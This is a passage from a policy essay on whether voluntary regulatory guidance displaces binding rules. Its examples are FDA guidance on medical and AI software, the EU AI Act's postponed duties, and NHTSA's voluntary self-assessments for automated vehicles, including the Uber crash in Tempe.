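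Firms can often rely on guidance even though it is not binding. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, issue letters saying they will not recommend action against a particular transaction. The letters give little legal protection, but the commission appears never to have taken action against a recipient who followed one in good faith. A lawyer for a large company told Parrillo that guidance from the Environmental Protection Agency protects a firm "98%" of the time. Firms can therefore get nearly the security of a rule from guidance that others had no right to comment on.

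In a 2007 article, the law professor Nina Mendelson argued that guidance can deprive the people whom regulation protects of both the chance to comment and access to the courts. If an agency loosens a safety requirement by regulation, opponents can comment first and can often challenge the final rule in court. A firm that dislikes strict guidance can ignore it and defend itself if the agency takes action, but patients have no such route. As Parrillo summarises the problem, a firm that follows permissive guidance never faces an enforcement case, so no court gets an occasion to examine the guidance. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, a patient who asks the agency to take action can seldom get a court to review its refusal.

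Mendelson proposed a right to petition agencies to change or withdraw guidance. Ronald Levin, another law professor, thinks people already have this right, because anyone may petition for a regulation and the agency must reply. Either way, people must notice the guidance before they can petition, and the agency must reply but need not issue a rule.

Parrillo therefore prefers to let people comment when the agency first drafts the guidance. Neil Eisner, formerly a senior lawyer at the US Department of Transportation, had never heard of a campaign group joining one of the department's individual enforcement cases, but he had seen such groups take part when the department consulted on guidance. A patients' organisation with two employees could read one draft policy on triage software but not follow every vendor that relied on the policy.

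Mendelson's argument establishes a loss of procedure but does not show that safety declined. An agency might have loosened the requirement even with public comment, as FDA did when it moved whole types of device to lower risk classes by binding decision. But comment lets outsiders point out a danger, and the agency has to explain why if it disagrees.

### Soft law that became binding

Voluntary measures can also lead to binding ones. The EU's ethics guidelines preceded its AI Act, and some US vehicle rules followed voluntary guidance. The clearest American example in AI is the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST cannot require AI companies to follow the framework, but state legislators have given it legal effect by citing it in statutes.

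Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required firms that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to run a risk management programme. The law made the NIST framework one of the benchmarks for judging whether a programme was reasonable. It also gave a defence to firms that discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the framework. A Texas law from 2025 gives a similar defence to firms that find a problem through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI.

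Here soft law probably made binding law easier to write rather than displacing it, because legislators could point to a detailed text that experts had already discussed. Complying with these statutes still does not amount to safety assurance. NIST's framework describes how an organisation should identify and manage risks, but it does not set a maximum error rate for a triage tool, so a vendor could follow the process carefully and still sell a tool that misses heart attacks. Binding laws can also be delayed. Colorado postponed its law in 2025, before it had taken effect.

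### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's 2026 delay looks like a stronger case of displacement, since lawmakers postponed binding safety duties they had already enacted. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, keeping records, arranging human oversight and reaching suitable accuracy. Lawmakers moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

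The delay affects the hospital's triage tool because the list of sensitive uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A European hospital could buy one in early 2027, before the new duties apply, although the EU's device rules would still cover a tool that counts as a medical device. The delay may last much longer for some products, because a system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

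When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main stated reason was that the supporting documents and institutions were not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to voluntary technical standards. A firm that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 target for finishing them, and some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission later missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

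On this account, the binding duties were late because nonbinding documents did not yet exist, which is the opposite of displacement. Nobody argued that voluntary guidance had made the duties unnecessary. The EU had designed a law that firms would struggle to follow without standards and guidance, so the delay in those documents became a reason to delay the duties. Finishing the guidance sooner would have removed the main argument for postponement.

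The stated reason for the delay may not have been the only one. The Commission included the delay in a package meant to reduce costs for business, and companies had lobbied for more time. The final dates also fit the stated reason less well than the original proposal did. The Commission wanted the duties to begin a set period after it confirmed that the supporting measures were available, with the dates in 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible start. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. This gave firms certainty, but the duties on triage tools will not apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

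### Displacement and mere sequence

Agencies often choose guidance because a binding rule is already unlikely, so the absence of a rule after guidance doesn't show that the guidance prevented it. Suppose a regulator considers 20 safety rules and abandons 10. It publishes guidance on eight of the abandoned subjects and two of the others. Guidance would appear to have stopped several rules, but the numbers would be the same if the regulator had first given up on the 10 rules for lack of staff or political support, then written guidance on eight of those subjects because it could do nothing stronger.

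The order of events inside the agency would help to separate these explanations. US agencies publish lists of planned rules, usually twice a year. A researcher could find safety rules that disappeared from these lists and check whether staff began work on related guidance before or after the agency lost interest in the rule. If the agency had already abandoned the rule for other reasons, withholding the guidance would not have revived the rule and might have left the public with less protection.

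## Medical software under FDA guidance

FDA has dealt with much medical software through guidance since the late 1980s, and in that time it has widened, narrowed and again widened the range of software it does not oversee. If guidance lets products reach patients before anyone has checked them, the effect should be visible in this field.

### From an unfinished draft to the 2022 guidance

FDA circulated a draft software policy in 1987 and revised it in 1989. In the draft, FDA proposed to leave software alone if a competent person could check the output before it affected a patient. FDA never finished the draft and didn't withdraw it until 2005. Cortez's warning about informal signals comes from this history. A stopgap from the early years of desktop computers was still FDA's general statement on software when hospitals were replacing their paper records. It is unknown whether the draft made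 hospitals adopt software sooner.

FDA next addressed phone apps, issuing draft guidance in 2011 and final guidance in 2013. By then it had cleared about 100 medical apps in ten years, 40 of them in the previous two. Clearances sped up after the draft appeared, but smartphone use was also growing quickly.

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for FDA by Faruq and Deoras (2026). They include administrative support, electronic patient records, wellness software and some decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. These exclusions are binding law, so FDA cannot reverse them by changing its guidance.

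FDA still had to explain which decision support software the law excluded. In an earlier draft, it planned not to enforce device requirements for some software that informed the care of "non-serious situations or conditions", according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The final version of September 2022 dropped this policy and read the exclusion much more narrowly. It also contained no enforcement discretion for tools used by patients or carers, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions with no legal basis and was holding back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

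A company that designed a product around the draft guidance might now need FDA clearance for it, so guidance can evidently tighten regulation as well as loosen it.

### Decision support software after January 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. The four criteria that software must meet to stay outside device law come from the 2016 law and did not change.

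| Criterion | What the software must do | Software that fails, in FDA's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excluded data | Avoid processing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from monitoring equipment | A program that detects an irregular heartbeat in an ECG trace |
| 2. Permitted data | Work with medical information about the patient, or with general medical information such as clinical guidelines | A program that uses genetic data with no established relevance to its recommendation |
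| 3. Recommendations | Support a health professional's decision without directing it | A program that gives one specific diagnosis, or one that advises patients |
| 4. Independent review | Let the professional check the basis of a recommendation and avoid relying mainly on it | An alarm for sepsis, which calls for immediate action |

The main change concerns criterion 3. In 2022 FDA treated a program as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated the risk of a particular disease. FDA still thinks a single specific answer fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

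Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, wonder why FDA used enforcement discretion instead of reading the criterion more broadly. Developers can sell the software either way, but FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion more easily. The software is legally still a device under that policy, so FDA could demand clearance again without claiming that the law's meaning had changed.

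FDA illustrated the policy with pairs of similar products. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, includes these examples.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
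| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment |

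These lines depend mainly on the data a program uses and how quickly the clinician must act, and none depends on a measured error rate.

Some of the lines FDA draws are also unclear. FDA gives no general test for when only one option is clinically appropriate, and a program that estimates a risk does not choose between options. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody can tell how far ahead a program must predict to qualify for exemption. FDA exempts software that makes a 90-day forecast after a lung transplant but oversees software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure, and it gives no time frame for the second example.

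For exempted software, FDA relies on clinicians to check the output, much as it proposed in the 1980s. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, which data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The 2026 version adds that makers should avoid overloading users with information, which Gonzalez and Newberger take as permission to disclose less. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that FDA is more likely to treat a program as a device if clinicians cannot see how it works, which gives AI developers a reason to explain their products.

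A hospital could use such a description to plan its own trial, but nobody at FDA checks before the sale that the description is accurate. A doctor who looks at one patient at a time can't check it either. If a program shows a 12% risk of a heart attack when the true risk is 6%, the patient will probably not have one, so someone would have to compare predictions with outcomes for hundreds or thousands of patients to find the error.

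The hypothetical triage tool would probably remain under FDA's oversight. FDA thinks a clinician who must act urgently has too little time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions fails criterion 4 and doesn't qualify for the new exemption. FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and expects time pressure to make it worse. In the January guidance, FDA therefore kept oversight of some of the software whose errors would be hardest for staff to catch.

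### Blood pressure on a wristband

On the same day, FDA widened its policy on wellness products. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) defines these as products that only promote a healthy lifestyle and pose a low risk to users and others. FDA does not intend to examine such products, even to decide whether they are devices.

In 2025 FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. FDA argued that measuring blood pressure was "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the wristband was a medical device regardless of WHOOP's wellness claims. Under FDA's new policy, a product that estimates blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels can still count as a wellness product, but it must not pierce the skin, claim to diagnose or manage a disease, or prompt specific medical action. A glucose sensor with tiny needles remains outside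 the policy even if the maker tells people with diabetes not to use it.

If a product shows values that resemble clinical measurements, the manufacturer should have validated them. FDA accepts the manufacturer's own tests or published research as examples of validation, and manufacturers don't have to send FDA the results before they sell the product. The manufacturer's own tests alone are not enough to assure safety.

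FDA states that a product's inclusion under the policy "does not establish" that it has been shown to be safe or effective. Few wristband buyers are likely to see that statement, because it appears in a document written for manufacturers.

FDA also does not intend to check whether makers of these products follow its rules on manufacturing quality or on reporting injuries and malfunctions. The exemption therefore removes both the review before sale and one of the main ways FDA would learn about problems afterwards.

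These products could falsely reassure users. Someone with high blood pressure may put off seeing a doctor if their wristband shows normal values. FDA allows a notice that a medical evaluation may be helpful, but the notice must not call the reading abnormal or mention a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger expect people to be confused if they are told to seek advice without being told why. The limit is meant to keep wellness products out of medical use, but it may make a useful warning easier to ignore.

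The new policy may help small companies most. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, large technology companies had sold heart-rate monitors without review for years, while smaller and more cautious firms asked FDA about similar products and learned that theirs were devices. This is consistent with Rogers's finding that the firms with the least FDA experience responded most when the agency relaxed its rules. Going straight to market can significantly affect the cost and timing of a launch, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026). The two law firms' accounts are lawyers' observations, though, and neither gives figures for how many people use the products.

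### Deregulation or clarification

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the January changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* calls them a significant shift and reports a third change. On 7 January, FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The guidance set out how a developer could show that a program's output was linked to the patient's condition, that it processed data correctly and that it worked for its intended patients.

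The withdrawal removed advice about evidence but not any legal duty to provide it. It also left some confusion because the version of the decision support guidance FDA issued three weeks later still refers developers to the withdrawn document. In Stern's study of heart devices, guidance about evidence was associated with shorter reviews, so withdrawing such guidance without a replacement could slow products that still need clearance.

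Other lawyers saw much less change. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the decision support guidance an incremental update. Covington thinks FDA softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. In September, Suzanne Levy Friedman of the law firm Honigman told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that FDA had not changed how it regulates AI and software that count as medical devices.

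The disagreement is partly about which document matters more. The new guidance on decision support is better described as a modest clarification. FDA kept its reading of the law, and some of the new wording only made explicit what it had implied in 2022, such as the statement that routine vital signs do not usually form a "pattern". The main exception is risk calculators, which FDA had treated as devices but now exempts in several examples. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, warn that risk scores could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

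The change for wearables was larger. FDA first warned a company about an unreviewed blood pressure feature, then later described a very similar feature as acceptable.

FDA made both changes without first asking for public comment. Its regulations allow this if prior comment is not feasible or appropriate, but Gonzalez and Newberger consider it unusual for changes of this size. Anyone may now comment on the documents, though FDA warns that it may not act on comments until the next revision. By then, patients' groups will have missed the stage when Parrillo considers them most likely to influence a policy. Earlier comments might also have shown that the time limits for risk predictions are unclear.

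### The August 2026 discussion paper

Seven months later, FDA did ask for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. These devices are harder to test because they accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to the same question. FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a policy change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that a same-day news roundup from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, mistakenly called the paper draft guidance.

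The paper proposes to judge risk on two scales. One measures how independently a device acts.

- **Non-directive information** leaves the decision open, as when a program gives a patient's risk of heart disease.
- **Action-directing information** points to a particular step, such as going to the emergency department.
- **Supervised action** means that the device acts while a clinician oversees it.
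- **Autonomous action** means that it acts alone.

The other scale measures how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information. The two scales can rank the same device differently, so a device that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat may pose less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

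FDA would look at what an answer leads people to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. FDA would also consider a device that sent everyone to the emergency department to be in error, since needless visits cause harm too.

Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that devices for patients might need stronger controls because patients often can't recognise a mistake. The January wellness policy is hard to reconcile with this reasoning, since it lets a company show blood pressure estimates to people who have no clinician to interpret them.

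#### Testing before sale

FDA modelled its idea for premarket review on the way doctors qualify. Developers would first run a device through standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including whether the device recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, and works equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. Developers would test the finished product because a general-purpose model may behave differently once it is built into a device.

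Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, they could use past patient records, trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases or a prospective study. They could also run the device silently alongside normal care, much as the hospital in the earlier example did with its triage tool.

For many devices, FDA suggests comparing performance with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Under the second standard, a device with the same error rate as the median clinician would not necessarily pose the same risk. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, and a colleague may catch them, while one program used in 500 hospitals would repeat the same mistake in all of them.

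In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers most of these methods reasonable and familiar from other devices. Lenz's main criticism is that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide in advance what counts as good enough when a device's answers vary.

#### Monitoring after sale

FDA is also considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after a device goes on sale. Makers could repeat the standard tests periodically, ask clinicians to review a sample of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which advises device companies and has long campaigned for this approach, argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

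That is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker one for testing less before launch. Suppose clinicians use a device 10,000 times a month and it makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses. Reviewers who check a random 2% of its answers will see 200 a month and find a dangerous error about once every five months, by which time the device will have made about 50. A silent trial of 10,000 cases would reveal about ten such errors before any patient was exposed. Monitoring becomes more valuable when performance changes after launch, for example because the supplier updates the underlying model.

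Lenz notes that in earlier guidance for other devices, FDA offered to accept less certainty before marketing in exchange for more data afterward, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. Some forms of monitoring might also require new legal powers. Without them, FDA could end up approving devices on less evidence and relying on companies to provide the rest voluntarily.

#### The comments

FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two scales as a guide to evidence but did not want them to determine which review a device must go through. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise describe similar devices differently. It also opposed treating every tool for patients as higher risk, and pointed out that showing information for discussion at a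 later appointment is safer than recommending an immediate change of medicine.

The Chamber's warning about sharp boundaries deserves attention because companies will design products around the boundary instead of the risk if a small difference in description brings a much heavier regulatory burden. FDA's January examples create this incentive, since a company can avoid review by predicting heart problems over a longer period.

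Responses to an earlier request for comment on monitoring AI devices were more clearly split. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for that reporting, and device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), FDA was still planning its policy on generative AI in early November. It had already opened a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies collect data from real use without first obtaining FDA authorisation. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. Unlike the wellness policy, the pilot ties permission to collecting evidence.

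FDA relaxed its policies in January and in August asked how to evaluate generative AI. This order matters less than it first appears, because the August paper concerns devices that FDA would still review. A generative product that qualifies for a January exemption would avoid the proposed tests.

Levy Friedman described most generative AI tools in medicine as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies concentrate on administrative tools and similar products while they wait to learn what FDA will require, because nobody wants to go first. If that is right, unclear requirements for reviewed products both delay AI and push companies towards products that nobody reviews. Good guidance on evidence could draw some companies back. Other firms seem less troubled. The head of Aidoc, which makes radiology AI, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

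### Clinical testing and recalls of reviewed devices

FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. Innolitics counts one exception, a tool from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. The tool uses a language model for conversation and an underlying fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

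The FDA reviewed these devices, but many went through without much clinical testing. According to American Hospital Association comments reported by 24x7, more than 96% of AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) process, a lighter review based on similarity to an existing device.

Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined FDA's public summaries for 903 AI devices in a 2025 article in *JAMA Network Open*. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56%, and said that none had been done for another 218. Only 41 of the studies were prospective and 12 were randomised trials. A summary can omit a study, so the true share of clinically tested devices may be higher. Laboratory tests may be enough for some products, such as software that sharpens an image.

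Some devices prove faulty after FDA review. In a 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues matched 950 AI devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, about 6% of the total. The most common reason was incorrect diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected products without reported clinical validation.

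The study supports more testing before sale, but it can't show how many recalls such testing would have prevented. Many companies don't test their devices clinically, and those that do may differ in other ways. The timing of the recalls is also hard to interpret, because FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently, and a device on sale for ten months can only have been recalled early. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls, perhaps because their products were more widely used or because the companies looked harder for faults.

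A recall does not mean that a patient was harmed, and sometimes a software update fixes the problem. The recall records show that review does not guarantee a safe product, but also that someone found and recorded the faults.

### AI note-taking

Many doctors now use AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Basic versions generally fall outside device law because they support administration and record-keeping, though a tool that also proposed a diagnosis might be covered. England's health service has published guidance specifically for such tools, while in the US they are exempt from review largely because of the 2016 law.

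Use of AI note-taking tools was growing well before January 2026. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes rose from 13% in 2023 to 21% in 2024. By June 2025, about 63% of US hospitals that used the records system from Epic, the largest supplier, had adopted an AI note-taking tool, though some may have given it to only a few of their doctors. At the Permanente Medical Group in northern California, 7,260 doctors used one in more than 2.5 million consultations over 63 weeks.

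The best safety evidence comes from hospitals and universities that chose to test the tools. Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two note-taking products or to their usual routine for two months. One product, Nabla, reduced the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group. The other, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, made no statistically significant difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant mistakes with both products and one mild safety incident.

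The doctors used the tools in roughly 15,000 consultations, enough to find common errors. But the researchers relied largely on doctors to notice and report problems, and a doctor in a hurry may overlook a missing allergy or a wrong dose. If one note in 1,000 contained an error that later harmed a patient, the trial would have included about 15 such notes, and most of the harm might have come after it ended. Across the Permanente group's 2.5 million consultations, the same rate would mean 2,500 harmed patients. Nobody knows the real rate, and it could be far lower, or lower than the rate for notes doctors write themselves.

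Hospitals can fill part of this gap. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that her medical centre and its peers examine AI tools closely before using them. She added that it is unclear who should make sure the tools keep working, and that vendors do not always do so.

### Before and after January 2026

Comparing medical AI use before and after the January guidance would reveal little about the guidance's effect. AI note-taking was already spreading under an exemption in a 2016 law. Other companies had also launched products without FDA review before the guidance. In 2024, for example, Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said it did not need to apply to FDA.

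Reported harm would be an even worse measure. Suppose a group of wearables causes 100 injuries a year and the makers report 50 of them to FDA. After the exemption, sales double and injuries rise to 200, but most makers stop reporting and FDA receives only 20 reports. The products would seem safer even though injuries had doubled. Comparing recalls would have the same flaw, because FDA records faults in the devices it reviews but hears much less about exempted products.

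FDA's paired examples offer a better starting point. Researchers could record when hospitals first used risk calculators on each side of the new line, and compare the change in 2026 with the earlier trend. They could also check whether companies redesigned or relabelled their products to cross the line. If many programs that used to predict heart attacks over the next day began to predict them over the next month, the guidance would have changed what companies claim. Researchers would need ward records to tell whether doctors were still using those programs to make the same urgent decisions.

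## Automated vehicles and bank AI: voluntary disclosure and missing guidance

FDA can exempt medical software from a review established by law, but the US federal government has no such review for cars. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and when developers began testing self-driving cars on public roads, no federal standard covered how well the software had to drive. NHTSA, the vehicle safety agency, responded with practice guidance and invited developers to publish reports on their own safety work. Bank supervisors, by contrast, excluded the newest kinds of AI in April 2026 from the guidance on checking mathematical models that they had given banks since 2011.

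### What NHTSA asked developers to publish

NHTSA issued its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016. It planned to ask developers for a safety self-assessment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later recounted that NHTSA had warned it might make the self-assessment compulsory. Thierer had already noticed the same hint.

A year later NHTSA replaced that policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which it called "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". The new version covered fewer topics. In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the removal of vehicle registration, which it considered a matter for the states, and of ethics, on which it saw no consensus.

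The twelve remaining topics include how the vehicle detects objects, the conditions it can drive in, how it reaches a safe stop when something fails, how the developer tests it, and what data it records in a crash. The guidance covers systems that do all the driving in at least some conditions, including those with no human driver.

For each topic, NHTSA let a developer state only that it had considered the topic during development or that the topic did not apply. NHTSA wanted concise information and told companies to leave out trade secrets. It set no thresholds because it thought no single standard existed for judging a developer's methods. A developer whose car often missed pedestrians at night could therefore truthfully write that it had considered object detection.

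NHTSA did not require anyone to file a report, or to delay testing until they had filed one, and it stated that the reports were "not subject to Federal approval". No official would assess them, whereas an FDA reviewer would judge the evidence that FDA had said it wanted for heart devices.

NHTSA also "strongly" encouraged states not to turn the guidance into law and to let the federal government alone regulate how automated driving systems are designed and perform. States license drivers and can restrict testing on their roads, and NHTSA argued that conflicting state laws could impede deployment. That is a reasonable worry for a company whose cars cross state lines, but NHTSA had no performance standard of its own. If every state had complied, no government would have checked how well the software drove before it reached the road. NHTSA could still order a recall if it found a safety defect,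 but usually only after the vehicles were in use.

This was an unusually open attempt to prevent binding rules while offering voluntary ones. States were free to ignore the request, and California, for example, continued to require permits.

### Who filed, and what the reports contained

By November 2019, only 16 companies had filed a report, while 62 had permits to test in California alone, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). About a year later, FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reported that 23 of California's 66 permit holders, about a third, had filed one.

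The index of reports in NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* listed 26 companies in August 2026, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. NHTSA had removed another nine whose links were no longer active, among them Uber and Argo AI. Tesla, which started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, was on neither list.

NHTSA lowered the number of reports it expects from 20 to 4 in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), its request to renew its permission to collect them. It estimated that each report would take 600 hours, about 15 weeks of work for one person. That is a small expense for a company building a self-driving car, so cost alone probably does not explain why most of California's permit holders had not filed by 2020.

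The reports vary greatly in quality. Becic of the NTSB told FreightWaves that some were detailed and technical "while some are marketing brochures". NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of its work on automated vehicles, concludes that the reports have "a very limited benefit". It explains that they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them, so many lack meaningful safety or technical information.

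The NTSB's summary does not include a count of the reports that lack detail, and a short report does not prove that a company was careless. NHTSA asked for brevity, and a careful company may have kept its best evidence private to protect its technology. But outsiders cannot tell that company from one that has no evidence.

Economists have argued that voluntary disclosure can work well because buyers assume the worst of firms that stay silent, which pushes every firm with good results to publish them. The argument assumes that someone can verify what firms publish. If a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one, publishing does little to help the careful developer or inform the public.

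### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself with one employee behind the wheel. Uber published its first self-assessment on 2 November, more than seven months after the crash.

The NTSB found weaknesses that a knowledgeable reader of a detailed safety plan might have questioned.

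- Uber had used two people in each test car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.
- The software did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk meant to cross the road. Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.
- To avoid braking for false alarms, the software delayed its response after detecting an emergency.
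- Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was off while Uber's system was driving.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. This suggests that Uber's engineers were capable of fixing the failure, but it does not prove that they should have foreseen it, because software that avoids a crash is easier to write once engineers know how the crash happened.

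The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not blame the crash on federal guidance, and there is little reason to think the guidance brought Uber onto the road sooner, since Arizona's governor had opened the state's roads to automated vehicles in August 2015, a year before NHTSA's first policy.

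Arizona's requirements were hardly stricter than NHTSA's. The 2015 order required only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct it if necessary. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the governor began requiring a written statement of compliance for cars with nobody inside. Uber's car had an operator, so Uber did not have to submit one. The state also had no process for checking these statements.

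The NTSB can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules. In its recommendations to NHTSA, it asked the agency to require a self-assessment from everyone testing automated vehicles on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate these reports continually and determine whether the plans included suitable safeguards, including monitoring of the operator's attention where relevant.

The evaluation would matter more than the filing requirement. If NHTSA had only required filing, Uber could have complied by stating that it had considered each of the dozen topics. A reviewer with the power to object could have asked how one person would stay alert for hours while also recording data, and what would happen if she did not.

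### NHTSA's reply

Jennifer Homendy, a member of the NTSB's board, accused NHTSA of having "put technology advancement here before saving lives". NHTSA (2020) answered the recommendations in a letter the following March. It declined to require the reports "at this time", saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information and that it thought the voluntary approach was the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety.

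The lack of agreed measures was an obstacle. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the US. By the rule of thumb used earlier for stent trials, a developer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. No company could have supplied this evidence before it started testing.

But the NTSB wanted NHTSA to judge whether a test plan had adequate safeguards, such as the cameras Uber installed after the crash to detect when an operator looks away. The NTSB had not asked for proof of a low death rate, and NHTSA could have assessed safeguards without agreeing on a measure of driving skill.

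The letter is some of the most direct evidence of displacement in US technology policy, because the agency rejected a binding requirement and gave its preference for the voluntary scheme as a reason. It isn't proof, because NHTSA had no plan for such a rule that the guidance could have interrupted, and an agency that disliked the idea might have refused even without a voluntary scheme.

Nine months after the letter, NHTSA asked for ideas on a possible framework for regulating these systems in *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The agency acknowledged that its regulatory notices had focused more on vehicle design than on driving-system performance. One proposal, for example, would have exempted delivery trucks with no occupants from carrying advanced airbags. The NTSB's summary still lists both of its Tempe recommendations without the note that marks others as closed.

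### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA imposed a binding duty to report crashes, though the NTSB had recommended a different requirement. NHTSA's Standing General Order required more than 100 manufacturers, developers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been active in the 30 seconds before. It also covered driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise them. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day and faced fines if they failed to.

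NHTSA has since loosened the order. From June 2025, companies had five days to report serious crashes. They no longer had to report crashes in which a car with driver assistance only needed towing, or minor automated-vehicle crashes that caused little damage.

A binding reporting duty lets regulators penalize omissions, as a crash in San Francisco shows. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over the omission. A developer faces no such penalty for leaving the same fact out of a voluntary self-assessment, or for never filing one.

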